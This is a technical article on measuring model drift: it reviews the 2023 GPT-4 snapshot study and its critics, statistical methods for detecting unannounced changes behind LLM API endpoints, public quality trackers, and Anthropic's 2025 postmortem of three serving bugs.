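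The March snapshot did better than a constant answer, but its score is not evidence that it could test for primes. If it treated the original 500 primes the same way in both tests, it got 488 of them right, and so about 352 of the 500 composites. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so calling a number composite only when its last digit is even or 5 would score about 84% on a random sample, the same as GPT-4. The snapshot may not have used this rule.

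This also explains why the critics' test and the revised paper's test gave such different results for the March snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Only about 900 of the roughly 16,900 composites in the range remain after that exclusion, so they tested the hardest twentieth. The revised paper's composites included much easier ones, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3.

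The March snapshot of GPT-4 sometimes worked through the steps of checking whether a number was prime, but it did not reliably draw the right conclusion from them. For 4323, it listed 17 possible factors and gave the quotient for each. It correctly divided 4323 by 3 to get 1441, but wrongly added that there was a remainder and concluded that 4323 was prime. In a transcript that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, it listed the possible factors of 19,997 and said that none of them worked, without doing any division. They said that a remainder for each factor would be clear evidence of reasoning. In another run on 19,997, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou print in their appendix, the snapshot did write out a quotient for each factor.

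The change of default may have come from the way the June snapshot handled the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2023, before the June snapshot's release. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether a number was prime, it nearly always began with yes or no, and it recognised fewer than half of the primes. When they added "Let's think step by step", the error rate fell to 10% or less. The earlier GPT-4 therefore already leaned towards "not prime" when it answered at once. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June snapshot replied with only yes or no even when told to think step by step, so it may have been answering the way the earlier GPT-4 answered a direct question.

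### Correct programs that failed

For the code test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They chose recent problems because the solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data. They told the models to return only code, and LeetCode's automatic judge ran each response as returned.

The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them as code. The marks are not valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole answer. Somebody rescored the answers without the marks and posted the counts on GitHub, and a post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)* repeated them. The judge had originally accepted 26 of the 50 March programs and five of the June ones. With the marks removed, it accepted 35 of the June programs.

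The revised paper reports the same counts as percentages, so a fall from 52% to 10% became a rise from 52% to 70%. Even the rise is uncertain with so few problems. If the two snapshots were equally good and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of nine or more problems about once in fifteen comparisons.

Narayanan and Kapoor said that the original test did not check whether the code was correct. They seem to have misread it, because the original scores of 52% and 10% match the share of programs that passed LeetCode's tests. The problem was that the test combined correctness and formatting in a single score, so readers could not tell which had changed.

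Formatting also helped the June snapshot on the Wikipedia questions. For this task, GPT-4 worked inside an agent, a program that reads the model's replies and runs the searches they specify. The agent accepted replies only in a set format. The March snapshot often found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the agent returned an error. This accounts for at least part of the jump from 1.2% to 37.8%. The jump therefore does not show a gain in knowledge, just as the original code result does not show a loss of programming skill.

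### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that the study had measured behaviour and that readers had taken it for capability. A model can be capable of something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring capabilities out or suppress them. We should therefore expect a model's behaviour to change much more between updates than its capabilities. (The division is less neat for a model like Cursor's, whose later training is meant to make it a better programmer.)

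The code results support Narayanan and Kapoor. The June snapshot solved at least as many problems as the March one, and a program that strips formatting marks would have recovered the solutions. Their own test on primes found no capability that GPT-4 could have lost. In an October 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence that capability had degraded, though slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

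In the revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou argued that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions and that this explained many of the other changes. They did not claim that GPT-4 had got worse overall. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose, which was a popular rumour.

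Their best evidence is the task of counting happy numbers. To test whether a number is happy, add the squares of its digits, do the same with the result, and continue. The number is happy if this ends at 1, as it does for 19, which goes to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range, with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| | No step-by-step instruction | With the instruction | Gain |
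|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% | 20.6 |

A change in the model's default answer cannot explain the March snapshot's 83.6%, because no constant answer scored close to that. By June, GPT-4 mostly answered that there was one happy number, regardless of the range. Without the instruction, it did slightly better than in March, so the drop came from losing nearly all of the instruction's benefit. A developer whose prompts relied on the instruction would have seen a severe regression, but one who never used it might not have noticed any change.

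The separate tests of instruction-following are less convincing. In one, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot failed because it capitalised the first letter of the word inside the brackets, which would break a strict program but wouldn't matter to most people. GPT-4 also became less likely to obey a request not to apologise or mention being an AI, and that fall, from 74% to 19%, is harder to dismiss. On simple text edits, GPT-4 followed single instructions about as well as before, with changes of −2, +4 and −1 points, but its accuracy fell by 24 points when it had to both remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

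Blind votes suggest that the June snapshot was less popular outside these tests too. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues began to rate the two GPT-4 snapshots separately on Chatbot Arena and gave the March one 1201 points and the June one 1152. On that scale, the older snapshot's expected share of wins in a direct contest is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1201-1152)/400}} \approx 0.57$$

So visitors who saw one answer from each version would pick the March answer about 57% of the time. The votes do not show whether visitors were reacting to mistakes or to shorter, blunter answers.

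The researchers were right that GPT-4 changed a great deal in three months and that some of the changes could break people's work. But the study did not show a general loss of capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor correctly pointed out, and the corrected code results suggest an improvement. It is unclear whether the June snapshot could still have counted happy numbers as accurately as the March snapshot. To find out, someone would have had to look for a different prompt that made the model work through the steps, and neither side reported trying this.

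The study also did not identify a cause in training. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could send questions to the snapshots but had no access to the data or rewards used to train them, and OpenAI declined to comment on the paper to Scientific American. Sayash Kapoor guessed in the magazine that fine-tuning after March had included fewer primes and more composites. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that a side effect of safety training might have been to make the model less talkative about mathematics. A reward for short answers would explain the terse replies equally well. The results don't show which of these explanations is correct, and they cannot explain the laziness complaints of late 2023, which began months after the June snapshot.

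### Rules for comparing two versions

A test for comparing models should make each possible answer correct equally often and report the results for each answer separately. Some tests still use sets of questions that all have the same answer. *SCE* (2025) tests methods for detecting false statements with 500 questions about whether a number is prime, where the answer is always yes, and 500 questions about US senators, where the answer is always no. The paper adds made-up wrong answers for the detector to catch, so the design can work there, but using the questions to compare two models would repeat the 2023 study's mistake.

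A comparison of model versions should use several prompts. On the happy-number task, GPT-4 gained five points or lost 48, depending on whether the prompt told it to think step by step. If versions rank differently under different prompts, the report should give the result for each prompt, because an average would hide the change that users notice.

A scorer should grade content and format separately. It should strip formatting marks and ignore capital letters before checking whether an answer is right, then record whether the original answer followed the requested format, since software that reads a model's output can fail over one extra character.

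A comparison should use the same settings for each version, including the temperature, system prompt and length limit, and run each version more than once. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, note that benchmarks still typically report a single run. A poster on the OpenAI forum proposed asking about each number 20 times and giving credit for at least 15 right answers. That helps to judge a single question, but the average over 500 questions is already accurate to within about four points, and many repeats would not have fixed a test made up entirely of primes. The poster's point about temperature matters more for complaints. According to the post, ChatGPT ran at a temperature of 1.0, so results at 0.1 may not match what its users saw.

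Finally, measure ability and default behaviour separately. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_1$ be the share of primes that the model calls prime and $p_0$ the share of composites that it calls prime. On a balanced test,

$$\text{ability} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{default} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_0)$$

The first number, ability, is zero for any constant answer, and the second, the default, is how often the model says "prime". From the estimates above, the March version of GPT-4 had $p_1 = 0.976$ and $p_0 \approx 0.30$, which gives an ability of 0.68 and a default of 0.64. In June the ability was 0.02 and the default was 0.01. But a model that almost always gives the same answer will have a low ability score even if it can tell the cases apart, so a low score together with an extreme default calls for another test with a different prompt.

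For tasks without a yes or no answer, making the same separation requires two sets of requests. Suppose a new version often leaves out the tests when a user asks for a rewritten function with tests. Sending the user's ordinary request to both versions shows how often each one leaves them out. Giving both versions the finished function and asking only for tests shows whether the new one can still write them. If it can, the user still has a valid complaint about the model's default behavior, and a more explicit prompt may restore the tests.

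## Detecting an unannounced change in a served model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou knew which version of GPT-4 had given each answer. A developer who suspects an unannounced change has only an endpoint, the address where a provider offers one model through its API, and must judge from the answers whether anything behind it has changed. Resending an old request at temperature zero and comparing the two answers word for word raises false alarms, because the answers can differ even if nothing has changed.

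### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero, the serving system always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which the lab sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight that gave it as New York City, and later differences produced the other versions.

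The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A model does a huge number of additions for every token. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic choose an order of addition that suits the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of a token's probability. This change is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then continues the answer from a different token.

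Thinking Machines Lab found that the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, so it rejected the common explanation that answers vary because a chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the lab used programs that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix increased the time for 1,000 requests to a smaller model from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt such programs, but they do not remove every difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, also depend heavily on the type of GPU and on how many GPUs share the model.

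A tester therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint gave answer $y$ to request $x$ in an earlier period, including variation from random sampling and traffic, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability now. The endpoint is unchanged if $P = Q$ for every request. Because this variation depends on traffic, it makes sense to collect samples for both periods at similar times of day.

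### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each of the two distributions. For two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ measure their similarity by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

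$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two old answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two new ones, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between an old and a new one. Suppose two old answers match in 20 positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match in only 16. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 32 = 8. To see whether chance could produce an 8, the tester shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result that large, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

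In simulations, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantized. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. The test rarely detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

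For an open-weight model, the tester can generate the reference answers at any time by running the published weights. For a closed model such as Claude, the tester has to collect them from the endpoint before the suspected change. A user who starts collecting answers only after noticing a problem has no earlier answers to compare them with.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost a dollar or less. Eleven of the endpoints did not match the published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B answers differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Azure's, DeepInfra's and Together AI's endpoints all passed. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, so passing is weak evidence that a provider serves a model at full precision.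 Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

The test is much weaker when a change affects only some requests, as Anthropic's infrastructure bugs did in 2025. If a share $s$ of requests goes to an altered model, the MMD shrinks to $s^2$ of its full value, so a fault in a tenth of the traffic produces only a hundredth of the full MMD. A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered differently from the official versions. It warns that passing does not guarantee that a reseller serves the real model.

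### Ranking one answer against many

A provider could evade an audit by looking for unusual, repeated prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations.

The tester sends 100 prompts to the endpoint and generates 100 answers to each of them with a trusted local copy of the model. The local copy then scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely tokens each chosen token was, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The endpoint's answer to prompt $i$ gets a percentile among the local answers:

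$$r_i = \frac{(\text{local answers with a lower score}) + U_i \cdot (\text{local answers with the same score})}{100}$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a damaged copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, they pile up near 1. A standard statistical test (the Cramér–von Mises test) measures how uneven the spread is.

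The experiments varied the share of traffic that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the rank test averaged 39.2%, 64.2% and 58.6%. The MMD test averaged 21.4%, 62.5% and 50.0% with the same number of requests. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. The rank test's average for 8-bit Gemma and Mistral was 4.9%, about what false alarms alone would produce at the 5% level. Hidden system prompts were easy to detect, with averages of at least 85%.

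The two tests mostly gave similar results on commercial endpoints. Both detected a difference between the local copy of Llama-3.2-3B and the versions served by Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials. Their results diverged for Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, where the MMD test detected a difference in every trial and the rank test in 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%.

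The rank test needs a local copy of the weights, so it cannot check a closed model.

### Tests that read a single token

Both of these tests cost too much to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper signal. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability of each of the top few tokens along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded these log probabilities. The values vary between identical requests because of the rounding noise, so the test compares their averages over several requests:

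$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. Shuffling again shows how large $S$ can get by chance.

One letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually change all the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for any prompt. To compare the methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models. Given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered copy, log-probability tracking scored the altered copy higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the MMD test and 87.8% for accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set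 of added weights, was much harder for every method to detect because it changes the model's weights far less.

At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, whereas sending the MMD test's 25 prompts once an hour costs $146. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

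Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged only jumps to at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in open-weight models. Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation, but a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could still produce that result.

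Most APIs return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use rounding noise to detect model changes behind such APIs. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are so nearly tied as the most likely next token that the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the endpoint then always returns the same token.

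The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one first token. The tester then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference, and three more times at every later check. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one of the two sets of samples counts as a change. With a single border input, this rule raises too many false alarms, because if two tokens are exactly tied, all three new samples will show the same one in 2 × (1/2)³, or a quarter, of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use five border inputs and average the size of the shift across them. This version distinguishes altered copies from unaltered ones about as well as log-probability tracking does, and an hourly check costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

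They found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the response did not include the first token the model wrote. Many frontier models also hide their reasoning, which limits where the method can be used. Batch-independent arithmetic would also make border inputs scarce, though on such a server simply comparing old and new answers would work much better.

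In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, eight endpoints changed persistently. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds. One of the eight changes has a public explanation: according to Together AI's changelog, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026.

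### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor that runs every few hours also accumulates false alarms. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is above 50% after 14 checks.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes by accumulating evidence over repeated checks. The system sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. The system compares each new fingerprint with a baseline and turns the result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the accumulated evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many comparisons the system makes. Once the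 evidence passes a set threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

In tests on the researchers' own server, the system detected changes to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The quantization result looks better than the rank test's, but it came from a different model and eight times as many requests.

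Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that served the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra registered as a change. DeepInfra may have updated its deployment, or its requests may have gone to different kinds of hardware. A developer could have blamed Kimi K2 for behaviour that depended on who was hosting it.

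These are the practical differences between the methods:

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or published weights | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit |
| Rank test | Published weights, run locally | 100, up to 30 tokens each | Most 8-bit versions |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier log probabilities from the API | 10, one token each | Changes that appear only after the first token |
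| Border inputs | Temperature zero, a visible first token, earlier answers | 15, one token each | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Earlier answers | 800, a few tokens each | Small changes in temperature, at first |

### Changed outputs, lower quality and new weights

All these methods can show that an endpoint's outputs changed. They cannot show that quality fell or that the provider replaced the weights.

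A model's outputs can change without getting worse. The missing space at Hugging Face made no difference to what the answers said, and a new version that is better in every way would also set off an alarm. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and found that distance explained only 39% of the variation. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both were bad at the task in different ways. To find out whether quality fell, someone has to score the answers or compare old and new ones blind.

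A model's outputs can also change while its weights stay the same. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at a company called Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware suppliers. From the outside, this looks the same as a new model. Usually only the provider can say what happened, but when Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

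A negative result from one-token tests doesn't prove that a complaint is wrong. A provider could make a model end its answers sooner by raising the probability of the token that marks the end. Users would complain that the model had become lazy, but the first token would usually be the same as before, so the tests would find nothing. The tests also cover only the API. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, they could have found no change in the API while users of the coding tool were getting worse results.

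### Daily benchmark trackers

Public trackers measure quality by running the same kind of test on the same models every day and publishing the scores. *Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude models on 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. It sends the questions through Claude Code with an ordinary subscription, so a drop in score could come from either the coding tool or the model. The site has removed 27 results from its history. Six used 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 were affected by usage limits or partial failures on the provider's side. Removing failed runs keeps the scores comparable but discards some evidence about the serving system.

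AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page covers 25 models, with three detectors for each. A detector starts after ten days of results and responds only to a sustained fall. As of 8 November 2026, none of the 75 had fired. A site with so many detectors has to set strict thresholds, because 75 independent tests at the 5% level would produce nearly four false alarms per round on average. Strict thresholds also make small regressions easier to miss.

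Another tracker, Marginlab, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker treats a change as statistically significant if it exceeds about 13.8 points on 50 tasks, 4.8 points on 350 or 2.3 points on 1,400.

The margin for 50 tasks is easy to check. If a model solves 60% of tasks on average, the 95% margin around the score of one run is

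$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 points. An unchanged model can therefore score 50% one day and 70% the next. Nor is a change of 14 points one that the tracker will reliably catch. If the true success rate falls by exactly the margin, the measured score will cross the line only about half the time.

To plan a comparison between two periods, one needs the number of tasks that gives a good chance of detecting a real fall. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each period needs

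$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates before and after. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 57%. The formula gives about 4,200 tasks per period, so a tracker that runs 50 fresh tasks a day would need 12 weeks of results before the change and 12 weeks after it. Detecting a ten-point fall takes about 380 tasks per period, and detecting a one-point fall takes nearly 38,000. With only 50 tasks in each period, the score would have to fall about 27 points, from 60% to 33%, for the tracker to have an 80% chance of catching it.

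A small tracker can miss a three-point fall that users could easily notice in work they do all day, so a steady score is only weak evidence against their complaints. Running more tasks is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

### What repeating the same tasks gains

The formula assumes that each period has its own random set of tasks, so part of the noise comes from one set being harder than the other. If a tracker reuses its tasks, their difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The only noise left is the variation in the model's results on the same task. Let $D$ be the share of tasks where one run succeeds and the other fails, and let $d$ be the fall in the success rate. The number of tasks is then roughly

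$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{D - d^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose $D$ is 10% because the model nearly always solves the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones. Detecting a three-point fall then takes about 860 tasks instead of 4,200. If the model's chance of solving each task is closer to 50%, the reduction is smaller. A tracker can estimate $D$ by running its whole set twice on the same day.

With enough computing power, pairing can also detect very small drops. Kübler and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, report that their tests can confidently attribute a 0.3% drop to real degradation. By the formula above, detecting a drop of 0.3 points would take about 17,000 tasks if the two versions disagreed on 2% of them. A company that hosts a model can run that many before releasing an optimised version, but few volunteers could do so every day.

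A tracker with 50 tasks can reach about the same precision as one with 860 tasks by running each task 17 times per period, but the result then applies only to those 50 tasks. If they are all short programming problems in English, a fault that affects only long files or Spanish prompts will not appear in the score, no matter how many times the tracker repeats them.

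## Tracing faults in the serving system

A fault that degrades the answers to only a small share of requests barely changes a benchmark score, even when the provider runs the benchmark. Anthropic had three such faults at once in August and September 2025. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August, but at first the company could not tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were so frequent and persistent that it opened an investigation. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which attributed the problems to bugs in its infrastructure.

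Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the model through Anthropic's own apps and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so a bug can affect one route to the model but not another.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, fix deployed 4 September | Worse answers |
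| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August, for Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 26 August, rolled back for Haiku on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September | Likeliest token sometimes missing |

### Short requests on long-context servers

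A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, its routing software mistakenly sent some short requests to these long-context servers, at first affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

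About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. At the peaks, a request through Anthropic was roughly ninety times as likely to be misrouted as one through Bedrock.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 requests, in five sessions of ten, and 0.8% of requests, or about 400, go to the wrong server. If the software routed every request separately, a third of the users would be affected, but hardly any of them more than twice. If each session stays with the server that took its first request, only about 39 users would be affected, but each for a whole session. Those users would report that Claude had become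 useless, and most others would reply that it worked as well as ever. Anthropic received contradictory reports of this kind.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. The fix reached all of the company's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests, or publish how much worse the answers were.

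### How the likeliest token disappeared

The other two faults affected how the servers chose tokens. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

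The compiler bug did the opposite and removed tokens that should have been there. To see how, it helps to know how a serving system narrows the choice before it draws a token. Nearly all of the model's token probabilities are tiny, but there are so many that a draw from the full list would sometimes produce nonsense. Anthropic therefore uses top-p sampling. The system ranks the tokens by probability, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keeps only the first $m$, where

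$$m = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} p_{(i)} \ge p \,\Big\}$$

The threshold $p$ is typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the model is writing a function that adds two numbers and has written `return a`. It gives `+` a probability of 0.970, `-` 0.015 and `*` 0.008, with the remaining 0.007 spread over everything else. With a threshold of 0.99, the system keeps those three symbols and draws one of them, picking `+` about 98% of the time.

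The system builds the list with a top-k operation, which finds the $k$ most probable tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic divides it among tens of chips, and ranking the probabilities requires moving data between them. Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation because it is faster, although it may miss some tokens. It should miss only tokens near the bottom of the list, where a mistake hardly matters. But if it misses `+`, the system has to choose between `-` and `*`, and the function will be wrong either way.

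Anthropic's engineers had already found in December 2024 that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they had added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced that problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes token probabilities in bf16, which keeps two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, can therefore speed up the calculations by doing some operations in fp32, and a default setting allows this.

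A simplified example shows how this can remove the most probable token. Suppose that token's probability is 0.4012. Near 0.4, bf16 can only store values about 0.002 apart, so it rounds 0.4012 to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability before rounding, 0.4012, and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high. The top token's rounded probability is 0.4004, so the second operation drops it. This is worse than the rounding noise that makes identical requests diverge, because that noise only affects the choice between nearly tied tokens.

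On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. They did not know that it had been hiding a second bug, in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results, so the sampler could again drop the most likely token.

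Because batch size varies with traffic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it, so they rolled back the code there too. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, moved more of the calculation to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

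### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers do spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks did not catch the degradation. One reason the company gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark may count a task as solved even if the model first wrote a stray Thai character, got an error and corrected it, but a user would have seen the mistake. Privacy rules also restricted when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked examples to reproduce.

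Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. How noisy an evaluation can be and still catch a fault depends on the share of requests the fault reaches. Suppose (the company published no such figure) that Claude normally solves 60% of tasks and that a fault costs 20 percentage points on the requests it affects. The sample-size formula for comparing two periods, with an 80% chance of detection, then gives:

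| Share of tested requests affected | Fall in the average score | Tasks needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as in early August | 0.16 points | About 1.5 million |
| 16%, as in the worst hour | 3.2 points | About 3,700 |
| 100%, a test of the faulty servers alone | 20 points | About 94 |

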